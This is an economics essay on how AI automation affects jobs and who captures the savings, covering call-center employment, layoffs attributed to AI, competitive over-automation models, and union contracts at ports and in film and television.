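Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who want a job but have stopped looking. This is compatible with the payroll study, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop is not unemployed, though they may earn less than a programmer would.

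### Call centers

Call centers come closest to a direct test, because software can now do much of the job and labor is neither scarce nor especially well paid. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) estimates that worldwide employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-over-year decline. The decline began in high-income countries.

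Call-center employment in middle-income countries used to track other office employment. Since ChatGPT's launch, it has stalled or fallen while other office employment has kept growing, so a general slump in office work does not explain the change. The timing fits AI as the cause but does not prove it, because customers also moved to apps and websites that need no agent.

The large operators talk openly about savings. Revelio Labs reports that TP, one of the biggest, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cuts, and that the chief executive of TaskUs expects AI agents to reduce customer support costs by 25% to 50%. Neither figure refers to jobs the companies cannot fill.

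As in trucking, high turnover lets employers shrink their workforce without dismissing many people. According to Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, the number of American customer service representatives fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, while 30% to 45% of contact-center workers leave each year. Even at 30%, employers could have made the whole reduction by not replacing about six weeks of departures. Vacancies in an industry like this one are therefore weak evidence of a labor shortage.

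Such turnover also suggests that agents earn small rents, meaning only a little more than their next-best job would pay. But Revelio Labs found that half of the workers in middle-income countries who move on take other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. People who quit by choice usually expect to gain, so some of these workers were probably pushed out and had been earning small rents. Only 10.8% of those who move go into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher.

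Employment in the Philippines, one of the industry's main centers, seems to contradict the global figures. Contact centers and related businesses there added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The industry association says AI has been good for the sector, according to Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026).

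Both sets of figures can be right. The Philippine total includes back-office work as well as calls, and jobs can grow in the Philippines while falling by more elsewhere. AI may even move jobs there. Fortune (2026) cites research finding that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%, and the economist Emma Harrington told the magazine that easier translation could also help countries trade labor. An American firm that replaces its own agents with an AI system and a smaller team in Manila would reduce total employment but add jobs in the Philippines.

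Outsourcing employment in the Philippines is also growing less than the industry had hoped. The industry planned to employ 2.5 million people by 2028, but its revised best case is 2.14 million. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that export revenue is still rising while job growth slows, as one would expect if each worker handles more. The Straits Times cites a study in which AI assistance helped support staff resolve 15% more issues an hour. If the number of issues stayed the same, a firm would need 13% fewer people, so employment holds up only if AI brings in enough extra business. American proposals to discourage firms from sending calls abroad may also be delaying some hiring.

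### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Many employers now say they are cutting jobs because of AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counted 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up from 43,994 in October. Employers attributed 20,992 of the November cuts to AI, bringing the AI-attributed total for the year to 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

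The November figure was more than 16 times October's. AI did not improve that much in a month, so the monthly count mostly depends on when a few large companies announce their plans. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to cut its supply-chain workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. If 6% of those workers retire or quit each year and aren't replaced, the company could cut 22% in four years without dismissing anyone. Much of that automation may be ordinary factory machinery rather than AI.

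Cuts attributed to AI rose by 160% from the first 11 months of 2025, while total cuts fell by 41%, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Cuts for all other reasons must have fallen by about half, partly because the federal government's mass layoffs had raised the 2025 total. But some employers may also have begun to cite AI for cuts they would previously have blamed on weak sales.

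Companies have a reason to attribute layoffs to AI even when the cause is something else. Saying that they hired too many people or are losing customers admits a mistake or a problem, while citing AI makes them sound efficient to investors. With workers and the public, companies usually have the opposite incentive, because a labor shortage is a more comfortable explanation for automation.

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. Salesforce, which sells business software, replaced 4,000 customer-support agents with AI. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites both cases. The Salesforce claim is easier to check because it specifies the work AI took over. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labor-data firm Lightcast say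 employers must specify in a layoff plan which work AI changes.

Several kinds of evidence suggest that AI was not the only reason, and sometimes not the main one:

- American firms in finance, information and professional services have been losing jobs since late 2022, before most of them could have automated much with generative AI. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) attributes the losses to firms correcting their overhiring during the pandemic and streamlining their operations, as well as to automation.
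- In the ADP payroll records, the gap for young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring. If AI were causing layoffs on a large scale, more people should have been leaving exposed jobs.
- Some companies dismissed their call-center workers and soon rehired people, according to *Where will call center workers go*. Either the AI could not do the work or customers did not want to deal with it.

A firm may also cut jobs because it expects AI to do the work later. It is then sincere in attributing the cuts to AI, but AI has not yet replaced anyone, and the firm may have to rehire if its expectation is wrong.

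### When the lost spending falls on other firms

Executives who cite AI often add that their competitors are doing the same. *The AI Layoff Trap*, by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, shows how competition could lead firms to automate more than is good for any of them, even if they all foresee the result. Workers are also customers, so layoffs reduce spending. A firm that automates keeps all the wages it saves but shares the lost sales with the rest of its industry.

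Suppose an industry has seven equal firms. A worker costs $20 an hour and AI can do the same work for $6, so automating saves $14 an hour. A displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so each automated hour costs the industry $7 in sales. The firm that automated loses only $1 of that, and its rivals lose the other $6.

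Firms start with the work that is easiest to hand over, and each further part costs more to automate. Suppose automating the next hour of work costs $20 times the share already automated. Each firm stops when that cost reaches $13, with AI doing 65% of the work. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $7 and stop at 35%.

In general, with N firms, each automates the share

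(s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

while the share that would maximize their total profit is

(s − ℓ) ÷ k

where s is the saving per hour, ℓ is the industry's lost sales per automated hour and k sets how fast the cost of fitting AI in rises. The table uses the numbers above and compares profit with an industry that doesn't automate.

| Number of firms | Share of work automated | Change in profit per hour of original work |
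|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +$1.23 |
| 2 | 53% | +$0.92 |
| 7 | 65% | +$0.33 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 |

A monopolist bears all the lost sales, so it automates the amount that maximizes its profit. With very many firms, the industry automates twice as much as a monopolist would, and its owners gain nothing. Workers also lose income, so automation in this model is not the transfer from workers to owners that critics usually describe. These results don't depend on whether workers earned rents or labor was scarce. The model predicts that AI automation will go furthest in industries with many competing firms.

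Falk and Tsoukalas find that more capable AI makes the problem worse. If AI produces more output per hour than a person, each firm expects to take customers from its rivals by automating, but no firm gains market share when they all do it. Agreements between firms would not hold, because each could profit by breaking them. A tax on profits or a basic income would not help, because neither changes what a firm saves by automating one more hour. A tax of $6 on each automated hour would help, because it charges each firm for the sales its rivals lose, and the seven firms would then stop at 35%.

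### How much depends on the assumptions

The size of the effect depends on how much of the lost pay would have come back to the industry as sales. Few people spend half their income on the products of the industry they work in. A share that high is more plausible for the economy as a whole, but when spending falls across the economy, a central bank can cut interest rates and the government can spend more. If these measures replaced all the lost spending, firms would have no shared loss of sales to ignore.

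In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. This assumption has only a small effect: if they spent half, the seven firms would automate 61% instead of 65%. Falling wages would also reduce automation, but Falk and Tsoukalas show that firms would still automate too much until wages fell nearly to the cost of AI. If displaced workers find better-paid jobs, however, automation raises spending, each firm ignores the benefit to its rivals, and the industry automates too little. Past studies of displaced workers found large and lasting losses of pay, which makes this case less likely.

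The model also holds the industry's output constant, so prices fall when spending falls. Customers get the same goods for less money, but the calculation of losses leaves out that benefit. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that measuring everything in money understates what people gain from more productive AI.

They offer no data on whether this is happening and accept that layoffs are still too few to make the effect visible. They suggest looking for industries where profits fall while firms lay off many people, since a technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits. Weak demand could also produce that pattern, so researchers would have to show that the layoffs came first.

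### Two possible outcomes instead of one

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a firm automates the same amount whatever its rivals do. In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) argue that the choice can depend on what other firms do. They model local service firms, such as law practices and design studios, that all use AI already. Each firm can either keep its full team working with the AI and charge more, or give part of the team's work to the AI. A team costs the same however many clients there are, while AI companies charge by use, so keeping the full team is worthwhile only if the firm has enough sales. Those sales depend on other firms' payrolls, because employees spend much of their pay locally while AI fees leave the region.

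Suppose a full team costs $100,000 a month and automating halves that. A firm with a full team spends 10% of its sales on AI fees, and an automated firm spends 30%. Clients outside the region spend $205,000 a month at each firm, and workers spend 60% of their pay on local services. Each firm then sells $265,000 of services a month if all firms keep their teams, and $235,000 if all automate. The table shows one firm's monthly profit.

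| | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its team | $138,500 | $111,500 |
| This firm automates | $135,500 | $114,500 |

Each firm does best by doing what the others do, whether they keep their teams or automate. Both outcomes can therefore last, even though every firm earns $24,000 a month more if all keep their teams than if all automate. In an automated region, a firm that rebuilt its team alone would earn less.

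Expectations matter in this model because firms can reorganize only occasionally. From the same starting point, they may automate if they expect the local market to shrink and rebuild their teams if they expect it to grow. Dorsey's prediction that most companies "will reach the same conclusion" as Block could therefore help bring that about. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, the prediction would have no effect because each firm would automate anyway.

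The remedies also differ. In Falk and Tsoukalas's *The AI Layoff Trap*, a tax is needed for as long as displaced workers earn less than before. In Banerjee and Wang's model, automated firms need to pay those that keep their teams only until every firm has rebuilt its team, because keeping a team is then profitable without the payment. Banerjee and Wang also find that local ownership can make the bad outcome more likely to persist, whereas in Falk and Tsoukalas's model owners' spending reduces excess automation.

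Better AI could remove the good outcome, in which every firm keeps its team. If automated firms spent 28 cents of each dollar on AI fees instead of 30, a firm whose rivals all kept their teams would earn $138,500 by keeping its own and $140,800 by automating. Every firm would then automate whatever the others did, and each would earn $119,200. Banerjee and Wang's model would have the same single outcome as Falk and Tsoukalas's, so its more hopeful result may hold only while a team adds enough to what a firm can charge.

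The models apply only where the people who lose their jobs, or those who depend on their spending, are also the firms' customers. That is plausible for a city's accountants and architects, but not for call-center agents in Manila who serve an American bank, since they never bought much from it. If the bank automates its calls, shops and landlords in the Philippines lose the agents' spending, and the bank's competitors in the United States lose almost nothing.

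## Who controls the gains from automation?

A bank that replaces call-center agents with AI may not keep the money it saves. Rival banks may force it to lower its fees, the AI company may charge enough to take most of the savings, and a union may win part of them for the remaining staff. Who gets the savings depends much less on why the bank automated than on who faces competition and what contracts allow.

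### Dividing one saving

Take the worker in the opening example who earns $26 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine that costs its vendor $18 an hour to supply. Replacing the worker saves $8 an hour in all. The vendor's price determines how much of this reaches the firm, and competition determines how much the firm has to pass on to its customers:

vendor's part = v − c

customers' part = p × (w − v)

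owners' part = (1 − p) × (w − v)

where c is the vendor's cost, v is its price, w is the wage and p is the share of the firm's saving that goes into lower prices. The three parts always add up to w − c, or $8.

| Market | Vendor | Customers | Firm's owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many vendors, and only this firm can use the machine | $0 | $0 | $8 |
| Many vendors, and rival firms automate too | $0 | $8 | $0 |
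| A second vendor with costs of $22, and the firm passes on half | $4 | $2 | $2 |
| A single vendor | $8 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose a firm pays workers $26 an hour, and vendors can supply automation that does the same work for $18 an hour. If many vendors have that cost, they will undercut each other until the price reaches $18. If the only other vendor has costs of $22, the cheaper one can charge just under $22. A single vendor can charge just under $26, which leaves firms almost no saving to pass on to customers, even if they compete with each other. A single vendor may charge less if it has to set one price for everyone. If it also sells to a firm that pays $23 an hour, it earns more by charging both firms $23 than by selling only to the first at $26, so the high-wage firm saves $3 an hour.

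The displaced worker loses the $6 rent in every row. If there is only one vendor, it captures the rent that a union once won from the employer. The wage also limits the vendor's price, so if the union had accepted $20, the vendor could have charged no more than $20.

Workers who stay can claim part of the saving too. If ten people stay for each one replaced and each wins an extra 20 cents an hour, they take $2 of the $8. They can do this only where the firm keeps some of the saving. In the second row customers get the whole saving, so a raise at one firm would leave it with higher costs than its rivals.

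Driverless trucks show how much a vendor's price matters. At Aurora's planned price, replacing the driver in the earlier example saves a carrier only 5 cents a mile. Competition from Kodiak or Waabi could push the price down.

### What happened at French firms

*What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2021) traces most of these claims in French manufacturing from 1995 to 2017, counting industrial machinery in general as automation. A firm may buy machines when its sales are already growing, so the researchers looked for firms that got better or cheaper machines for some other reason. French firms tend to keep the same foreign machine supplier for many years, so the researchers compared firms whose suppliers became more competitive with firms whose suppliers did not.

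| Outcome at the firm | Effect of 10% more machinery |
|---|---|
| Sales | About 3% higher |
| Employment | About 4% higher |
| Profits | About 10% higher (95% confidence interval roughly 1% to 19%) |
| Average hourly wage | No clear change |
| Labor costs as a share of sales | No clear change |

Producer prices were also 1.1% to 2% lower in industries where machinery grew by 10%. This is only a correlation, because there was too little data to use changes in suppliers to estimate the effect on prices. Owners and customers therefore seem to have gained, as in the third row of the first table, while workers as a group gained jobs but not higher pay.

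Some of those jobs came at the expense of other firms. Employment fell slightly at French competitors, and industries as a whole added jobs only where they competed with imports. In those industries, 10% more machinery was associated with about 4% more jobs, compared with 1.7% in more sheltered industries, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Aghion and colleagues conclude that customers switched from foreign producers to cheaper French ones. One objection is that their measure includes machines that help workers rather than replace them. They respond that such machines should have added jobs in the sheltered industries too.

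Some workers can lose pay even when a firm's average wage doesn't change. Automating firms created more jobs but also eliminated more. If a firm dismisses 10 people and hires 14 others at the same rate, its average wage stays the same even if all 10 end up in worse-paid jobs. Mileni Munari later compared similar workers and estimated that French automating firms paid 5% to 7% more than others, so less experienced new hires may have lowered the average in the earlier study and hidden a raise.

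James Bessen, Maarten Goos, Anna Salomons and Wiljan van den Berge used Dutch records to follow individual workers, including those who left their firms. After a firm made a large investment in automation, its existing workers were more likely to leave, and over five years they lost roughly a tenth of one year's earnings on average. Most of the loss came from days without work, not lower hourly pay. The average includes people who kept their jobs, so those who left must have lost much more.

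### Higher wages with a smaller share

The average hourly wage equals output per hour multiplied by labor's share of output. If output is $100 an hour and workers get 60%, they earn $60. If automation raises output to $110 and cuts their share to 57%, they earn $62.70. Their pay rises by 4.5%, while capital owners' income rises by 18%, from $40 to $47.30.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that in the United States and 11 other rich countries, automation that lowered labor's share of income would raise average pay. For the United States, they calculate that a 1% fall in the share (from 60% to 59.4%, for example) raises the average wage by 2.4%, and that the falling share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth from 1954 to 2019.

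The estimate assumes competitive markets, but Autor and Kausik say that wages should fall if rent extraction or market power is reducing labor's share. An employer who holds down pay by threatening to automate would be one such case. Output stays at $100, but labor's share falls to 57%, so pay falls to $57. We can't tell from the national figures alone which case applies. Autor and Kausik cite the rent dissipation study as one of the alternative explanations.

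The figure of 2.4% is also fragile. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is one, close to their American estimate of 0.92, their formula for the raise is approximately

λ × ln k − 1

where λ is labor's share and k is capital per hour of work. With a share of 0.6 and $270 of capital per hour, it gives 2.4%. If the same capital is entered as 0.27 thousand dollars, it gives a pay cut of 1.8%. A change of units cannot alter what automation does to pay, so the general point, that a smaller share of a larger output can be worth more, is more reliable than the estimate.

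Workers who own shares also receive some of the gains that go to owners. In the model in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar 2026), the profits from replacing workers raise the return on savings only to the extent that domestic households own those profits. Suppose savings of $100 earn 5% and automation brings in another $4 a year. The return rises to 9% if households own all of the $4 and to 6% if they own a quarter of it. A household with no savings gets nothing either way. Household consumption falls in a scenario with concentrated ownership and rises in one with broader ownership, but the scenarios also differ in productivity and in how many workers lose tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ownership.

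### Selling the work rules on the West Coast docks

A contract can settle in advance how the gains from automation are divided. In October 1960 the Pacific Maritime Association, which represents employers at West Coast ports, and the dockworkers' union, the ILWU, signed the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization*, probably the best-known bargain of this kind. The union gave up rules that had limited the size of loads, fixed the number of men in a gang and led to dockworkers handling the same cargo more than once. Employers could introduce labor-saving devices and did not have to hire unnecessary men, but they could not make any individual work at an onerous pace. If the two sides disagreed about how many people a new method needed, the employer's number applied until an arbitrator decided.

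In return, the employers paid $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million already collected, for a total of $29 million. The money guaranteed a minimum number of paid hours a week and paid for other benefits, including early retirement. The guarantee applied when new methods reduced the work available, but not when trade declined.

The terms left some workers and some risks out:

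- Only men who were already fully registered qualified, so later recruits and casual workers had no claim.
- If the fund ran short, the benefits would shrink in proportion.
- If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, which was roughly their whole daily contribution.

The union's part was also a fixed sum. Workers would have received half of the saving if the new methods saved employers $10 million a year, but a tenth if they saved $50 million. The union got its money even if the machines saved less than expected, but employers kept any savings above that sum.

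West Coast ports still use the same kind of exchange. According to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights*, employers won the right to introduce new technology in 2002 and automation in 2008. In return, they gave workers higher pay and pensions, minimum staffing at automated terminals, and the work of repairing the equipment. Under the association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* (2025), registered dockworkers who cannot get full-time work, whether because of technology or for other reasons, can receive a guaranteed weekly income.

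Longshore workers who remain registered have kept very high pay. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025) puts average earnings in 2024 at $243,000, counting only members paid for at least 2,000 hours. Employers have an interest in publicizing high pay, and the average includes foremen, who earned about $360,000. But ordinary longshore workers in this group still averaged about $226,000. Allowing automation has not removed their rents, although the figures do not show how many jobs there would have been without it.

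### Limiting the machines on the East Coast

Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts belong to the International Longshoremen's Association, which long refused even semi-automated equipment. In October 2024 about 45,000 of them went on strike for three days. They returned to work after employers agreed to raise pay by 62% over six years, taking the top hourly wage from $39 to $63, but the two sides had not yet agreed on automation.

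Dockworkers and port employers on the East and Gulf coasts reached a contract agreement in January 2025. According to an unnamed source quoted in Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025), ports would have more freedom to modernize but would have to hire new workers when they did, and full automation was ruled out. *Strike Averted* (2025), a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, mentions a framework for semi-automated gantry cranes. Nearly 99% of voting union members approved the contract, which lasts until September 30, 2030, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*.

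The union's president, Harold Daggett, said that the contract provided "full protections against automation". The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* also cites press reports of a compromise that lets operators use technology as long as it does not affect jobs. The reported compromise is more plausible, since the contract would not need a framework for new cranes if it banned them all.

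A hiring requirement changes which machines are worth buying. A port that has to keep a worker paid $26 an hour alongside a machine that costs $18 an hour saves no wages, so it will buy the machine only if moving more containers brings in at least another $18 an hour. The port therefore has no financial reason to buy equipment that only replaces people.

The ILA also gains from busier ports. Its contract includes a royalty on each container, paid in full to the union, according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*. If new cranes let a port handle 20% more containers, royalty income grows by 20%, whereas the 1960 fund would have stayed the same. But the members have limited this income by ruling out full automation, which might have raised traffic further.

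### Film writers and actors

In film and television, the dispute is partly about who can use a person's past work. The writers' current contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030 and keeps the AI terms that the Writers Guild of America won after its 2023 strike. Studios cannot use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit, cannot require writers to use AI, and must disclose any AI-generated material they give writers. According to the Guild's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, a studio that licenses scripts for training a commercial AI system must now also notify the Guild, which can ask to discuss the license and any payment to writers. The contract does not require the studio to pay writers, so the studio keeps the license fee unless the Guild can win a share.

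Actors got more detailed terms. More than 90% of those who voted approved their new contract in June, though only about 19% of members took part, according to Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*. It runs until June 2030 and treats a digital replica, which imitates a real actor, differently from a synthetic performer, which imitates nobody in particular. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) gives the main terms:

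- A studio that uses a replica it did not create has to pay at least the daily minimum for an actor, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where an actor would have earned them.
- For films and shows that start shooting from July 2027, a studio needs the actor's consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica.
- During a strike, a studio cannot use a replica where it needs the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work.
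- A studio should not give a human role to a synthetic performer unless this brings "significant additional value", even compared with a replica.

The strike rule affects bargaining power most directly. Studios cannot fall back on replicas during a strike, so actors can hold out for more even if no studio ever wanted to replace them.

The actors' union had considered asking for more, including a "Tilly Tax" named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A producer who cast a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund what a human would have earned in the role. If an actor cost $1,200 a day and a synthetic performer $200, the tax would raise the synthetic performer's cost to $1,400, so a studio would use one only if it looked better or saved money elsewhere. Studios rejected the idea, partly because they had not yet used synthetic performers, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New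 AI Protections*.

A studio has to notify the union and bargain, and if it breaks the rule, the union can seek damages from an arbitrator. Damages can exceed what the actor would have earned, which matters because the union will not win every case. Suppose a studio saves $1,000 by breaking the rule. If the union won half of its cases and received $1,200 each time, the studio would expect to pay $600 and would still save $400. Damages would have to be above $2,000 for the studio to lose money on average. The contract does not define "significant additional value", so nobody can yet say how often the union would win. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects this uncertainty and a delay of about a month to deter studios.

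Under SAG-AFTRA's commercials contract, an advertiser has to pay at least 1.5 times the minimum session fee for a replica performance that the actor would otherwise have given in person (ILN IP Insider (2025), *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect*). In October 2026 the union's members approved new television animation contracts that expand AI protections (Ray (2026), *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). These terms bind only companies that have signed with the union. Other producers can use synthetic performers freely, and if audiences accept them, those producers' lower costs will put pressure on the studios that signed.

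### Remedies if labor is scarce

If firms automate because workers are scarce, there is little reason to discourage automation, since it frees people for other work. The problem is the work that machines cannot do yet, such as home care. The usual remedies for shortages there are higher pay, more training and more immigration, and there is a serious objection to each.

Higher pay can draw people into an occupation. But if labor is scarce everywhere, an employer who recruits workers leaves another employer short. Higher wages also give employers more reason to automate. Where the government sets the price of care, taxpayers would have to fund the raise.

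Training increases the number of qualified people, but they may not stay in jobs with poor pay or conditions. Public money for training could also subsidize employers whose own choices drive workers away, like the truckload carrier in the earlier model, which cut pay when training became cheaper.

Immigration brings in workers without waiting for anyone to train, but employers can use it to avoid improving pay or conditions. A visa that ties a worker to one employer gives that employer monopsony power. When the bracero program ended, excluding foreign workers did not raise farm pay but did speed up mechanization, so a country that admits more workers may adopt some machines later.

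### Remedies if firms are removing rents

If firms automate to remove rents, giving workers a say before a firm buys a machine could prevent some of the waste. Representatives who know the machine's price can offer a wage below it, like the union that settled for $23. European workplaces where representatives had real influence used more new technology, so consultation need not stop investment. The main objection is that representatives answer to current members, so they may block an $18 machine that would raise total output, or protect registered workers at the expense of newcomers, as the 1960 dock agreement did. A company can also put its machines where the union has no members, as Hyundai plans to do in Georgia.

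Under gain-sharing, the firm automates and compensates workers from the saving. With the $18 machine, a firm could pay the displaced worker the full $6 an hour of lost rent and still keep $2. But if rivals automate without compensating anyone and cut their prices by $8, the firm that pays $6 will lose money. Gain-sharing is therefore easier at ports, where one contract covers most competing employers along a coast, than in call centers, where clients can move their calls to another country.

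A tax on automation could correct the firm's calculation. The right tax equals the worker's rent, which is $6 in the example. The table shows this tax applied to two machines when the wage is $26.

| Machine and tax | Scarce labor: next-best job pays $26 | Rent: next-best job pays $20 |
|---|---|---|
| $24 machine, no tax | Firm buys it, society gains $2 | Firm buys it, society loses $4 |
| $24 machine, $6 tax | Firm does not buy it, society misses $2 | Firm does not buy it, society avoids the $4 loss |
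| $18 machine, $6 tax | Firm buys it, society gains $8 | Firm buys it, society gains $2 |

The tax stops the wasteful purchase and still allows the productive one, but it also stops a useful purchase where labor is scarce. To avoid this, the government would have to know which workers earn rents, and economists can only estimate that for large groups. The tax also does nothing for a worker who is replaced anyway unless the government pays the revenue to them. (The case for taxing automation because it reduces rivals' sales is separate and does not depend on rents.)

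Aghion and colleagues also object that a country acting alone to discourage automation may lose the jobs it wants to protect, because customers will buy from foreign firms that automate. Their evidence supports this for French industries that compete with imports. The objection is less relevant to hospitals, ports and local trucking, whose customers cannot easily buy the service abroad.

Governments could instead tax equipment and labor at more similar rates, which would not require them to identify rents. But the American plants that benefited most from tax breaks on equipment also hired more people, so ending those breaks could reduce employment.
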